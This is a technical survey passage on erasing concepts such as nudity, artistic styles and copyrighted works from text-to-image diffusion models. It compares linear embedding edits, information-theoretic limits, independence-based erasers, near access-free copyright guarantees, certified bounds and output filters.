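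If the fit were perfect and the safe prompts kept their old outputs, the two groups of prompts would have the same average keys and values at this token. This is the equal-means condition behind linear guardedness, but it would hold only for one token and for prompts that follow the templates. The least-squares fit balances errors across its lists, so it does not enforce this condition exactly. Even exact equality at each token separately would not be enough, as the hat-and-scarf example showed.

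To apply LEACE to the whole prompt, a developer would have to treat all 77 vectors as one embedding. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion, each vector has 768 entries, so the combined embedding would have 59,136 entries and its full covariance matrix about 3.5 billion. Projecting out the difference in means would avoid that matrix and give the same linear guarantee, but sampling error would be a serious problem with so many dimensions.

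*TRCE* follows the linear edit with a second stage that trains the denoiser's self-attention layers and query matrices, which process the picture instead of the text. The original model makes two noise predictions for a partly denoised picture, one guided towards the unwanted concept and one towards its safe opposite. Training moves the edited model's prediction closer to the safe one than to the unwanted one, by a set margin. Training uses only the first half of the denoising steps, when the outlines of the picture form. A separate loss term keeps the edited model's predictions for the empty prompt close to those of the original model.

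Chen and colleagues report a better balance between erasing the concept and preserving other abilities than the methods they compare. Their reason for adding this stage is more relevant to the linear theory. They wanted to prevent unwanted pictures more reliably after editing the text pathway. RECE, an earlier method, repeats the closed-form edit in rounds. Chen and colleagues judge that this makes erasure only somewhat more robust, but they were proposing a competing method.

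### Exact edits for a list of prompts

A linear edit can have an exact guarantee about particular embeddings instead of averages. Least squares may change concepts it was meant to preserve, so Zhang, Cheng and colleagues make preservation a strict requirement in *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*.

Let W₀ be the original key or value matrix and c the embedding of the concept to erase. The method uses two projections:

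1. Project c onto the space spanned by a list of safe embeddings. The result, c*, is the replacement.
2. Find the smallest change to W₀ that sends c to the output for c*, with no effect on any embedding in a second list of concepts to preserve.

The solution is

W = W₀ + W₀(c* − c)·xᵀUᵀ/‖x‖²,  with x = Uᵀc

where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors spanning all the directions perpendicular to every preserved embedding. If p is a preserved embedding, Uᵀp is zero, so Wp = W₀p. For the listed target, xᵀUᵀc equals ‖x‖², so Wc = W₀c*. Both results are exact, provided that c is not itself a weighted sum of preserved embeddings. Preservation also extends to every weighted sum of the preserved embeddings, as Zhang and colleagues prove.

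There is a close connection to linear erasure. If the safe list and the preserved list span the same space, the formula simplifies to

W = W₀(I − uuᵀ)

where u is c − c* scaled to length 1. This is the simple subtraction with β = 1, applied to the embedding before it reaches W₀. The only difference is the choice of direction. LEACE takes it from the average difference between prompts with and without the concept, whereas this method takes it from one listed embedding. The result is linearly guarded only if the two directions happen to be the same.

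For example, let the preserved embedding for "painting" be (1, 0, 0) and the target for "Van Gogh painting" be (1, 1, 0). The replacement is (1, 0, 0), and the edit sets the second coordinate to zero. A longer prompt that describes Van Gogh's brushwork might have the embedding (1, 0.3, 0.8), which the edit turns into (1, 0, 0.8). If prompts for other paintings average zero in the third coordinate, both a linear probe and the denoiser can still detect the style.

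The exactness can extend to the picture in a narrow case. If the prompt reaches the denoiser only through the edited matrices, and every token vector in the prompt, including the end-of-text vectors, is a weighted sum of preserved embeddings, the edit leaves all keys and values unchanged. The model then draws the same picture as before from the same starting noise. Likewise, if the edit gave every token of an unwanted prompt exactly the keys and values of a safe prompt, the model would draw the safe prompt's picture. Nonlinear layers would make no difference, because they would receive identical inputs.

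That would be a stronger guarantee than LEACE's, but only for prompts on the list. A small change in wording produces new token vectors, and the theorem does not bound how much the picture may then change. Developers also cannot keep extending the preserved list. With 768-dimensional embeddings, preserving 768 linearly independent embeddings would leave no direction to edit. Zhang and colleagues suggest preserving only concepts closely related to the target, or reducing a long list to its main directions. The second option no longer exactly preserves whatever lies outside those directions.

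The paper defines the goal of erasure as keeping the probability of an unwanted picture at or below some tolerance δ for every prompt in the target set. Its preservation theorem concerns the output of a matrix, so it does not provide a value for δ. The paper reports that its method matches or surpasses earlier ones at erasing objects and styles in several versions of Stable Diffusion and in FLUX, and that it better preserves other concepts. For prompts outside the lists, the evidence is these test results rather than a proof.

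### Steering away from a concept or removing it

An edited generator may stop drawing a concept because the prompt no longer leads to it, or because the model can no longer draw it. The horse-and-motorcycle swap was clearly the first kind of change. At β = 2, SDXL no longer drew horses when asked for horses, but it drew them when asked for motorcycles, so the parts of the denoiser that turn noise into a horse still worked.

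Any edit confined to the prompt embedding, the key and value matrices or the cross-attention outputs changes the prompt information that reaches the rest of the denoiser, but leaves the other layers as they were. Folding the edit into the weights makes it harder to bypass, but does not remove what the model has learned about the concept.

Steering an image generator reliably away from a concept may prevent most of the harm if an online service controls every input and its users write ordinary prompts. It gives less assurance when users can download the model or when the system accepts inputs other than a written prompt.

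To test whether an edited denoiser has lost a concept or has only been steered away from it, researchers can give it a partly noised picture of the concept and a neutral prompt. A denoiser that has lost the concept should turn the picture into something else, while one that has only been steered away may complete it. The CLIP scores in *MidSteer* do not test this, because every picture starts from a prompt that names an object. The second stage of *TRCE* comes closer to removal because it trains the layers that process the picture, but it trains them only on pictures whose generation began with the unwanted prompts.

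Researchers have repeatedly restored apparently erased concepts by optimising the inputs to edited models. A low detection rate on a fixed set of prompts is therefore evidence about those prompts and similar ones, but it does not show that the generator cannot draw the concept from other inputs.

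## Guarantees on the embedding that would bound the image

To limit the pictures, a developer must either combine linear guardedness with some fact about the generator or replace it with a stronger condition on the embeddings. Let R be the erased embedding, and let f(x) be the probability that a detector finds the concept in an image drawn from embedding x, given random starting noise. The detection rate is q₁ = E[f(R) | Z = 1] for prompts that express the concept and q₀ = E[f(R) | Z = 0] for the others. Several conditions limit the gap between these rates:

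| Condition on the erased embeddings | Condition on the generator | Largest possible gap between q₁ and q₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Equal class means | f has curvature of at most M | (M/2)(v₁ + v₀) |
| Wasserstein distance W between the classes | f changes by at most L per unit of distance | L·W |
| Total variation distance T between the classes | none | T |
| Independence from Z | none | 0 |

We derive the first three bounds from standard mathematics. The last row also follows from the data-processing inequality, which Belrose and colleagues use in *LEACE*.

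### Equal means and limited curvature

Suppose that both classes have mean μ, and that the second derivative of f along any straight line stays between −M and M. Taylor's theorem then gives

f(x) = f(μ) + ∇f(μ)·(x − μ) + error,  with |error| ≤ (M/2)‖x − μ‖²

Averaging over one class removes the middle term, because the average of x − μ is zero. The class's detection rate therefore differs from f(μ) by at most (M/2)v, where v is the mean squared distance of the class's embeddings from μ. This holds for both classes, so their detection rates differ by at most (M/2)(v₁ + v₀), where v₁ and v₀ are the two classes' values of v.

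If v₁ = v₀ = 10, a curvature of M = 0.1 gives a bound of 1, which is useless because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. With M = 0.001, the bound is 0.01, or one percentage point.

The hat-and-scarf example shows that we can't improve the formula without assuming more. The function f(a, b) = (1 + ab)/2 is 1 for matching outfits and 0 for clashing ones. Its curvature is at most ½, and every embedding has a squared distance of 2 from the mean, so the bound is ¼·(2 + 2) = 1, which equals the actual gap.

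The curvature has to be small only in the region that the erased embeddings occupy. Defenders of linear erasure have in mind a denoiser whose response to "horse" depends only on the direction that LEACE removes. In that case, f is constant over this region, M is zero, and linear erasure equalises the rates exactly.

But f can also vary for other reasons. Suppose that after the edit, "a cowboy crossing the prairie" always produces a horse, "a bowl of fruit" never does, and their embeddings are a distance d apart. Since f can't go below 0 or above 1, it must be flat at both ends and rise by 1 in between, which requires a curvature of at least 4/d² somewhere. In the example with v₁ = v₀ = 10, d must exceed 6.3 for the bound to fall below 1, and must be at least 63 for it to reach 0.01. The typical (root-mean-square) distance between embeddings from the two classes is about 4.5. So this bound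 is unlikely to help with a generator that follows its prompts closely, even if the actual gap is small.

### When the two classes are close together

The Wasserstein distance W is the smallest average distance we would have to move one class's embeddings to give them the other class's distribution. If f changes by at most L per unit of distance, the detection probabilities of any two embeddings differ by at most L times the distance between them. When we pair the embeddings of the two classes to achieve the minimum, the average distance within a pair is W, so the classes' average detection probabilities differ by at most L·W. For example, L = 0.2 and W = 0.05 limit the gap to one percentage point.

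W is at least the distance between the class means. LEACE makes the means equal, which lowers this bound to zero, but W can still be large. In the hat-and-scarf example, the means are equal but W is 2, because every matching outfit is two units from the nearest clashing one.

L depends on the whole generator, including its settings, and will usually be larger at the guidance scales people use than at s = 1.

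### A bound for any generator

The total variation distance T is the largest difference between the two classes in the probability of any single event. It bounds the gap because the average of f(R) within a class equals the probability that f(R) exceeds a threshold t, averaged evenly over t between 0 and 1. For each t, that probability differs between the classes by at most T, so the averages of f(R) also differ by at most T.

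The bound holds for any denoiser, guidance scale and detector, even if the denoiser is retrained on the erased embeddings. If R is independent of Z, T is zero and the rates are equal. But R must include all the token vectors together, and the prompt must not reach the denoiser any other way.

LEACE gives almost no protection by this measure. Nearly all prompts still have distinct embeddings after the edit, so the embedding almost always determines whether a prompt asks for a horse, and T is 1 or close to it. To lower T, an eraser must give prompts from different classes the same embedding or add random noise.

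In principle, adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the embedding would work, because it limits T to at most about 0.4·W/σ. With W = 1, a bound of five percentage points would require σ = 8. Embeddings in the earlier example typically lay only about 3.2 from their mean, counting all entries together, so adding this much noise to each entry would drown out the prompt.

A probe can give only a lower bound on T. If the larger class makes up a share m of the prompts and the probe has accuracy a, then T is at least (a − m)/(1 − m), apart from sampling error. For example, if the classes are equally common and the probe is 97% accurate, T is at least 0.94.

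### Equal rates may both be high

Even perfect independence controls only whether the concept's appearance depends on the request. It does not control how often the concept appears.

Suppose a generator draws a horse for 95% of the prompts that ask for one and 2% of the others. An eraser that maps every prompt to the same vector achieves independence. If the denoiser draws a horse from that vector 40% of the time, both rates become 40%. Users who ask for a horse get one less often, but everyone else gets one twenty times as often as before. Independence would also hold if the generator drew a horse in every picture.

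Equal rates are sometimes the goal. For example, a developer might want the word "confident" in a prompt for a portrait of a doctor to have no effect on how often the doctor is drawn as a man. For nudity or a living artist's style, the rates also have to be low.

A developer could get more from independence by choosing the distribution of the erased embeddings. If the eraser left ordinary prompts unchanged and gave horse requests the same distribution of embeddings as those prompts, both rates would be 2%. In general, q₁ is at most q₀ plus the gap, so any of the bounds above on the gap limits q₁ once we know q₀. To establish q₀, the developer has to examine images or use a guarantee about them.

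All these rates are also averages over prompts. If one prompt in a thousand always produces the concept and the rest never do, the average rate is 0.1%, but a user who finds that prompt can use it repeatedly.

### How much of the prompt must go

A constant vector already achieves independence, so the practical question is how much of the prompt can survive. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an upper limit on this amount in bits. The entropy H(X) measures the uncertainty about the original embedding X, and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the concept label Z. The mutual information I(R; X) measures how many bits the erased embedding R reveals about X.

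The theory makes these assumptions:

- The eraser receives the embedding but not the concept label.
- There are finitely many possible embeddings, before and after erasure, and finitely many concept values.
- No embedding occurs with two different concept values.
- There are more possible embeddings than concept values.

Perfect erasure is then always possible, and it can keep at most H(X | Z) bits. The proof starts from an identity that holds for any three variables:

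I(R; X) = I(R; Z) + I(R; X | Z) − I(R; Z | X)

Perfect erasure makes the first term on the right zero. The last term is zero because the eraser has access to Z only through X. This leaves I(R; X | Z), which can't exceed H(X | Z).

Under these assumptions X determines Z, so the unavoidable loss is H(Z) bits. That is one bit for a concept in half of all prompts and 0.47 bits for a concept in a tenth of them. In the hat-and-scarf example, the four equally likely outfits carry two bits. Hiding whether the colours match leaves at most one bit, and an eraser can reach that limit by keeping the hat's colour and discarding the scarf's.

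The eraser can reach the limit only if the classes also have the same number of possible embeddings, with the same set of probabilities. It can then pair each embedding of one class with an equally probable embedding of the other and give both the same output, as it does with the outfits.

Prompts for an image generator are unlikely to satisfy this condition. Suppose half of all prompts ask for a horse, either in a field or on a beach, equally often. Of the other prompts, 90% ask for fruit and 10% for flowers. One perfect eraser uses two outputs with equal probability. It sends field prompts to one output and beach prompts to the other, but it must choose at random where to send each fruit prompt, because sending them all to one output would make that output too common. This eraser keeps 0.55 bits, below the limit of 0.73.

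Another perfect eraser leaves fruit and flower prompts unchanged and randomly turns each horse prompt into one or the other. It keeps only 0.29 bits, but a developer who wants to stop a generator from drawing horses would probably prefer it. The number of bits doesn't show which prompts are damaged or whether the surviving information is useful. For instance, when all embeddings are equally likely, a random pairing and one that matches horses in fields with motorcycles in fields both reach the limit, but a frozen denoiser would draw very different pictures from them.

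The construction in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* also uses a separate mapping for each class. The eraser doesn't receive the label, but the label can be computed from the embedding because no embedding belongs to two classes. The eraser in effect contains a perfect classifier for the concept, so refusing the prompts is again simpler.

In tests on synthetic data with known distributions, the construction removed the concept completely, and it reached the limit when the classes met the extra condition. INLP and LEACE kept more information about the embeddings but still revealed the concept. The other tests used the construction to remove gender from GloVe vectors and religion from an OpenAI model's embeddings of online comments. It hid the concept better than competing methods did, but the exact guarantee no longer applied because the researchers had to estimate the distributions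 from samples.

A developer might accept a small leak to keep more of the prompt. According to the same theory, an eraser that keeps k bits more than H(X | Z) must leak at least k bits about the concept. By a standard inequality between mutual information and total variation, a leak of I bits allows a gap of up to about √(1.39·I) if the classes are equally common. Even a small leak can matter for images, since a hundredth of a bit could permit a gap of about 12 percentage points.

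### Finding the eraser

A perfect eraser can exist without anyone being able to find it. In *LEACE*, Belrose and colleagues conjecture that, unless we know in detail how the data arose, it is intractable to edit embeddings to hide a concept from every nonlinear adversary without destroying other information.

They support this with an argument from cryptography. They suspect that erasing a concept is at least as hard as extracting it. An embedding could contain the concept label in encrypted form, and under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm could decode it without the key. An eraser that can't tell which entries carry the label would have to discard every entry that might. If the data came from a known algorithm, cutting the link between the concept and the embedding at its source might be enough to erase the concept.

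This conjecture is about the worst case and is compatible with the existence result, which assumes that the developer knows the full distribution of embeddings. Even with that knowledge, finding the randomised mapping that keeps the most information is NP-hard in general, although a fast approximation comes within 0.53 bits of the lowest possible entropy for each class's mapping. Learning the distribution of vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries is probably harder.

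The cryptographic case may also matter less for image generators than for privacy. A denoiser is an efficient computation, so without the key it can't use an encrypted label to draw a horse, and T overstates the danger. We only need to hide the concept from computations that the generator and detector can carry out. However, a denoiser trained together with its text encoder, or on its outputs, could learn a code that looks like noise to an outside probe.

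### Training towards independence

Recent nonlinear erasers try, through training, to make the embedding nearly independent of the concept label. Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, measures dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which sums the squared covariances between functions of the embedding and functions of the label. With suitable kernels, its population value is zero only if the embedding and the label are independent.

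Kernel erasers remove the concept linearly from one fixed set of nonlinear features. Obliviator instead trains an encoder whose output should hide the concept even after an adversary applies a further nonlinear transformation. This problem has no closed-form solution, so Obliviator works in rounds. In each round, it:

1. trains an encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the concept while keeping the output dependent on the original embedding and, if labels are available, on a task such as predicting professions;
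2. transforms the output to make the useful information easier to find, without making the concept easier to find.

Akbari and colleagues note that HSIC is limited in what it can detect from a finite sample, because sufficiently complicated functions can appear to covary with the concept even when the variables are independent. The method therefore favours smooth functions and assumes that any real dependence is smooth. A denoiser that responded abruptly to small differences could violate this assumption.

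Simai and colleagues use HSIC only to remove the concept and rely on an autoencoder to preserve the rest. The encoder produces R from X, and the decoder tries to rebuild X from R and the concept label. Training minimises

average ‖X − d(R, Z)‖² + λ·HSIC(R, Z)

where d is the decoder and λ sets the strength of erasure. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the encoder can drop it from R without making reconstruction worse.

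Their theorem assumes that an injective function produces X from the concept and a second variable U, which contains everything else and is independent of the concept. If reconstruction is perfect and R is independent of Z, then

I(R; X) = H(X | Z) = H(U)

So R keeps as much as any independent representation can. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* gives the same limit, and the assumptions about U imply that the classes meet the condition for reaching it.

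The theorem assumes independence, the property a user of the eraser most needs, and shows that nothing besides the concept is lost. Simai and colleagues say that their guarantees apply to representations that meet the conditions, and that training on finite samples may not produce one. They also prove that, under further conditions, a representation with a small reconstruction error preserves most of U, but that result doesn't limit how much of the concept remains.

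The independence of U and Z is also an idealisation. Landscapes may be far more common in Van Gogh prompts than in other prompts, and full independence would then require removing some information about the subject too. In a simulation, Simai and colleagues gradually made one of three coordinates of U depend on the concept. A nonlinear probe stayed at chance throughout, while the encoder lost more and more of that coordinate and kept the other two.

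On biographies, where guessing the majority gender is right 53.7% of the time, the method preserved professions much better than Obliviator at similar levels of gender accuracy:

| Embeddings from | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
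| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

The ranges for Obliviator cover versions with and without profession labels. The autoencoder never used those labels. Profession accuracy was 80.5% on unedited BERT embeddings, so strong erasure still lowered it by about 6 percentage points. Simai and colleagues ran the comparison, which included their own method, and reported the best of five training runs for each method.

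The formula above implies that T is at least 0.20 for the LLaMA embeddings, given 63% gender accuracy. An image generator with this much dependence left in its prompt embeddings could still have a 20-point gap. For BERT, the lower bound is about 0.05, but stronger probes could raise it.

Simai and colleagues also tested independence directly on two sets of tweets, where the concept was whether the author wrote in African-American or Standard American English. They compared the HSIC with its values after shuffling the labels, in a test that wrongly rejects independence about 5% of the time. With 1,000 tweets per test, none of the 20 tests on either set rejected independence. With 5,000, 13 did on one set and 10 on the other. Erasure had reduced HSIC by a factor of at least 67, but the embeddings still depended on the concept.

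### From erased codes to a working generator

Apart from simulations, these tests all used embeddings of text, mostly from language models, and none involved an image generator. Applying the autoencoder to an image generator would raise a further problem, because R is a code of 512 numbers that a frozen denoiser was not trained to use. A developer could decode each prompt's code with the label set to "no horse", which would return embeddings in the original format. If R were independent of Z, the decoded embeddings would be too, since the decoder would use the same label every time. Under the ideal conditions, and a mild additional one, each request for a horse would become its counterpart without a horse.

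Simai and colleagues similarly replaced the final internal vector at every word in the language model Qwen2.5-7B with a decoded "non-toxic" version, for the concept of toxicity. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely the text is under the original model, rose from 3.44 to 2,807, so the output was unusable. Decoding with the original label did similar damage, which suggests that reconstruction error was the cause.

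They then kept the original vector and added only the difference between the "non-toxic" and "toxic" decodings. This lowered the average toxicity score from 0.163 to 0.074, with a perplexity of 3.81. But the result still contains the original vector, so the independence of R no longer extends to the model's input. Full replacement was more workable with a larger code of 2,048 numbers, which gave a toxicity score of 0.050 and a perplexity of 10.9.

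An autoencoder that edits the prompt embedding before the denoiser would have to reconstruct it only once, even though the diffusion model uses it at every step, so errors might accumulate less than in a language model. But the autoencoder would have to handle all of a prompt's token vectors at once, whereas in the experiments on biographies and tweets it received only one vector per text.

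## Guarantees stated on the images themselves

A developer can also try to bound how often the finished images show the concept, without proving anything about the embeddings or the denoiser's response to them. The bound might come from a comparison with a safer model, a sample of test images or the error rates of a filter. Developers can also leave the concept out of the training data, although a model may still learn to draw it later.

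### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, developed a guarantee for copyrighted works. For each work C in the training data, it uses a "safe" model that never had access to C. A generator p is k-near access-free if

p(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏ · safe_C(y | x)

for every such work C, prompt x and output y. Summing over outputs extends the inequality to any event, such as the event that the image is substantially similar to C. If the safe model would produce such an image by coincidence once in a million attempts, k = 5 limits the generator to 32 in a million, or 3.2 in 100,000.

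The definition follows US copyright law, which requires a plaintiff to show both that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are substantially similar. Coincidental similarity is legal, so the guarantee only needs to limit how much more often the generator's images resemble C than a safe model's images do.

To build such a generator, Vyas and colleagues:

1. split the training data into two parts, so that each copyrighted work appears in only one of them;
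2. train a model on each part, q₁ and q₂, so that at least one of the two has never seen any given work;
3. combine the models by giving each output a probability proportional to the smaller of q₁(y | x) and q₂(y | x).

For each image, take the smaller of the two models' probabilities. These add up to 1 − T, where T is the total variation distance between the two models' outputs. Dividing by that sum gives the combined model's probability distribution and guarantees k ≤ −log₂(1 − T). Suppose each model reproduces a different memorised picture half the time, and otherwise both draw from the same distribution, which contains neither picture. Then T is ½ and k is at most 1. The combined model never produces either picture, because one of the two models gives it probability zero.

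For diffusion models, the sampler draws from a model trained on all the data and rejects a draft if its probability under that model is more than 2ᵏ times its probability under q₁ or q₂. Because the probability of a finished image is hard to compute, the test compares the probabilities of the whole denoising process. The training data was CIFAR-10 plus many copies of two extra images, which made up about 2% of the total. The ordinary model reproduced both images. With a threshold of k = 500, the sampler rejected 3.5% of drafts, and none of 2,000 released images copied either one.

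The guarantee itself allowed an image to be up to 2⁵⁰¹ (about 10¹⁵¹) times as likely as under a safe model. Vyas and colleagues argue that this bound could still be meaningful, since a safe model might produce a particular CIFAR-10 image with a probability of about 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. But that estimate covers only exact copies. Many slightly different images may count as substantially similar to a work, so the bound is useful only if the safe model's total probability of producing any of them is below 2⁻⁵⁰¹. *What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (2026) cites recent research that found such guarantees can be numerically uninformative.

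### Repeated prompts and descriptions of ideas

Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a near access-free model can still let users copy training data exactly.

One weakness is that the bound applies to a single output. At 3.2 in 100,000 per image, a user who generates 100,000 images has up to a 96% chance of getting at least one copy. Cohen gives a more extreme example, a model that is as close as we like to coin flips but still lets a user reconstruct the entire training set by asking enough times. With k = 0.1, for instance, a model can answer a question about one bit of the data correctly 53.6% of the time. A user who asks 1,000 times and takes the majority answer will be right about 99% of the time.

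The guarantee is also weak against prompts that describe a work's ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. Cohen constructs a training method that stores each picture with a description of its ideas and returns the picture when a prompt matches that description. After the split, the model that has the picture returns it with certainty, while the other might produce it with a probability of one in a trillion. The combined model uses the smaller of the two probabilities, which is zero for every other picture, so it always returns the copyrighted one. The theorem still holds because k is about 40 for this prompt, and 2⁴⁰ times one in a trillion is about 1, so the bound allows the model to copy the picture every time.

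Both examples use models designed to fail, and Cohen accepts that near access-freeness may offer useful protection in many natural settings. But he also discusses an attack by Li, Shen and Kawaguchi that reliably produced infringing images from a text-to-image model with this kind of protection. The evidence isn't conclusive, because their version of the algorithm differed from the original.

Cohen's alternative covers everything a user does with a model, including all their prompts. It compares the user's chance of copying a work with the chance in a "clean room", where the same user works with a model trained without it. If the chance in the clean room is at most β, the chance of copying with the real model is at most κ. He proves that differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single training item, achieves this with

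κ = (e^ε·N + 1)·β + N·δ

where ε and δ measure how strong the privacy is and N is the number of copyrighted works that the training data gives access to. Each work's protected content may appear in only one training item.

For ε = 5, δ = 0 and N = 200,000, a user who accepts a 10% risk of copying needs a β of about three in a billion. Cohen's illustration gives one in a million, which does not fit his formula. He conjectures that a conscientious user can achieve a β between one in a million and one in a billion, but nobody, including the user, can check this. He also considers it hopeless to assemble data this clean for pretraining a large model. Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of items is more realistic.

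### From single works to broad concepts

The inequality holds for any event, including "the image contains nudity", but the method of building the generator is harder to extend to concepts. Vyas and colleagues intend C to be a single work, not an artist's collected works, because copyright does not protect style. If a work appears in up to m training items, their method splits the data into m + 1 parts so that at least one part lacks it. A concept that appears in a million images would therefore require training a million and one models.

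A developer could instead train one reference model on data without nudity. But a model is much more likely to produce a broad concept by accident than a copy of a particular picture. A factor of 2⁵⁰⁰ may be tolerable when the reference probability is 2⁻⁷⁶⁸⁰. If the reference model draws nudity in one image out of 1,000, however, the guarantee allows nudity in 3.2% of images at k = 5 and in 100% at k = 10.

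*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* describes a simple way to keep k small, which is to generate n drafts with the safe model and choose one by any rule. This is near access-free with k = log₂ n, so choosing the best of 32 drafts gives k = 5. The chosen draft can show nudity only if at least one of the drafts does, which has a probability of at most n times the rate for a single draft. The method works as well for nudity as for a single painting. However, every picture comes from a model trained without the concept, so the protection depends on how well the concept was excluded from the training data.

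### Testing a sample of images

Without a reference model, a developer can still estimate how often the concept appears. Suppose the developer generates one image from each of 3,000 randomly drawn prompts and detects the concept in none of them. If the true detection rate were p, the probability of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.1%. The developer can therefore state with 95% confidence that the detection rate is at most 0.1%.

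If a detector finds nothing in n images, the upper bound on the detection rate is about 3/n. The 2,000 images without a detection in the CIFAR-10 experiment give a bound of 0.15%, and showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million such images.

The calculation doesn't depend on how the generator works, but its result holds only for the detector and the distribution of prompts used in the test. If the detector misses a fifth of the images that show the concept, the bound on the true rate rises from 0.1% to 0.125%. A change in the prompts can matter far more. In *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026) attacked versions of SD-Turbo, a fast variant of Stable Diffusion, that developers had edited to remove sexual content. The attacks' success rate against the closed-form edit of Gandikota and colleagues was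 0% with 100 queries and 65% with 10,000, and it was still rising.

A random sample of prompts is still the right test for some purposes. The developers of a children's drawing app need to know how often ordinary requests lead to unsuitable pictures, and they can use a bound on the average for this, as long as the test prompts resemble what children type.

### What "certified" erasure covers

Mansi and colleagues designed a certificate that covers more than a fixed list of prompts. For each concept, they:

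1. move the embeddings of test prompts to many nearby points along a direction associated with the concept;
2. use a classifier to check whether each new embedding still expresses the concept, and count any that don't as potential failures;
3. generate images from the others and use a second classifier to look for the concept;
4. add the two failure rates, the error rates of both classifiers and a margin for sampling error.

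They illustrate this with violence in the unedited SDXL-Turbo:

| Part of the bound | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| Embeddings that no longer expressed violence | 26.8 |
| Images in which the classifier found violence | 15.8 |
| Error rate of the embedding classifier | 13.4 |
| Error rate of the image classifier | 13.7 |
| Margins for sampling error | 4.0 |
| Total | 73.7 |

The certificate guarantees, with 99% confidence, that the model draws violence at most 73.7% of the time under these conditions. Most of that 73.7% comes from measurement uncertainty, and less than a quarter comes from violence the classifier found in images.

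The paper bounds an average over embeddings in the neighbourhood of the concept and over the starting noise. A few of those embeddings could therefore still produce the concept every time, even though the paper describes the bound as holding uniformly over the neighbourhood.

The sampling margins may also be too small. They assume that the 138,156 embeddings and 12,270 images are independent, but all of these are variants of 714 prompts. If we treat each prompt as one independent observation, the same inequality gives margins of about 7 and 6 percentage points for the first two rows of the table, instead of 0.5 and 1.5.

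Mansi and colleagues then certified two models after six kinds of erasure. Averaged over the concepts in each category, the bounds ranged from 5.1%, for artistic styles after a closed-form edit, to 71.1%. In 32 of 36 comparisons, the bound was higher than the success rate of every attack they tried. In the other four, an attack's success rate exceeded the bound. For example, after an edit called MACE, one attack on artistic styles in SD-Turbo succeeded 50.2% of the time, above the certified bound of 42.7%.

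This is possible because the attacks used prompts outside the distribution the certificate covers. Mansi and colleagues describe these prompts as hardly coherent and consider the omission a minor limitation, but an attacker doesn't need coherent prompts. The search direction in step 1 is also the weight vector of a linear classifier. If a denoiser extracts the concept from embeddings nonlinearly, it could draw the concept from ones that a search along this direction never reaches.

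In *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025) try to make the images independent of whether the prompt contains the concept. They train the generator against a discriminator, a network that predicts from an image whether its prompt contained the concept. If prompts with and without the concept are equally common and the best possible discriminator is right 51% of the time, the rates at which a detector finds the concept in the two sets of images differ by at most two percentage points. But a trained discriminator, like a probe, may miss differences that a better one would find, and the detector may find the concept at equally high rates in both sets.

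Fu and colleagues claim that independence protects against every distribution of adversarial prompts. This doesn't follow, because independence equalises only the averages over prompts, and an attacker needs just one prompt that works.

The paper's formula for the remaining leakage is also wrong. It limits the mutual information between the label and the image to log(1/(1 − 2e)), where e is the best discriminator's error rate. When the discriminator is always right, e is zero and leakage is at its maximum, yet the formula gives a limit of zero. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks, but its theorems give no guarantee for a trained generator.

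*Semantic Surgery* (2025) includes a theorem about a linear edit of the prompt embedding. The edit subtracts an estimated multiple of a concept direction v. The theorem assumes that the correct multiple would bring the embedding to within a distance ξ of the same prompt without the concept, and that the estimated multiple is off by at most δ. It also assumes that a score for the concept's presence changes by at most λ per unit of distance. The score after the edit is then at most

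λ·(‖v‖·δ + ξ)

plus a term for imperfect separation between concepts. With λ = 0.1, ‖v‖ = 10, δ = 0.02 and ξ = 0.3, the main term is 0.05. If we could verify the assumptions for a generator, this would be a useful bound. But the assumption that subtracting one direction nearly recovers the prompt without the concept is a version of the linear representation hypothesis, which may not hold for the concept in question.

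A guarantee can also exclude particular images for every prompt. *Shielded Diffusion* (2024) proves that a modified denoising process never produces an image within a chosen distance r of any image on a list. At each step, the process predicts the finished image and moves away from a listed image if the prediction comes too close. The guarantee's usefulness depends on whether distance matches what people mean by similarity. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If these run from 0 to 1 and we measure distance on them directly, brightening each value by 0.05 moves the image about 2.8. A radius of 2 would therefore exclude the original but allow a slightly brighter copy. Because the list contains images, the method could exclude particular paintings by Van Gogh but not his style.

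### Filtering the output

A filter checks each draft image and releases only those in which it does not detect the concept. Suppose half of the drafts show the concept, and the filter misses 1% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. Out of 10,000 drafts, it releases 50 of the 5,000 that show the concept and 4,750 of the 5,000 that do not. About 1% of the released images therefore show the concept (50/4,800 ≈ 0.0104).

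The system keeps drawing until a draft passes, so the share of released images that show the concept depends on the prompt. If 99% of a prompt's drafts show the concept, and 99 of these pass for every 95 of the others that pass, then 51% of the released images show it.

Limiting the number of drafts gives a stronger guarantee. If the system makes only one draft per request and returns an error when the filter rejects it, at most 1% of requests produce an image with the concept, even if every draft shows it. With up to ten drafts per request, the maximum is about 10%.

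These limits don't depend on how the denoiser reads the prompt, so they hold even if it recovers a concept that a linear eraser was meant to hide. Erasure and external filters also work well together, although Kim and Qi present erasure as an alternative to filters. If an edit reduces the share of drafts that show the concept from 50% to 5%, the same filter lowers the share among released images to about 0.06%. An imperfect linear edit can therefore be worth using even if it has no guarantee of its own. This assumes that the filter still misses only 1% of the images that show the concept. Developers would have to check that, because an edit may leave fainter traces that are harder to detect.

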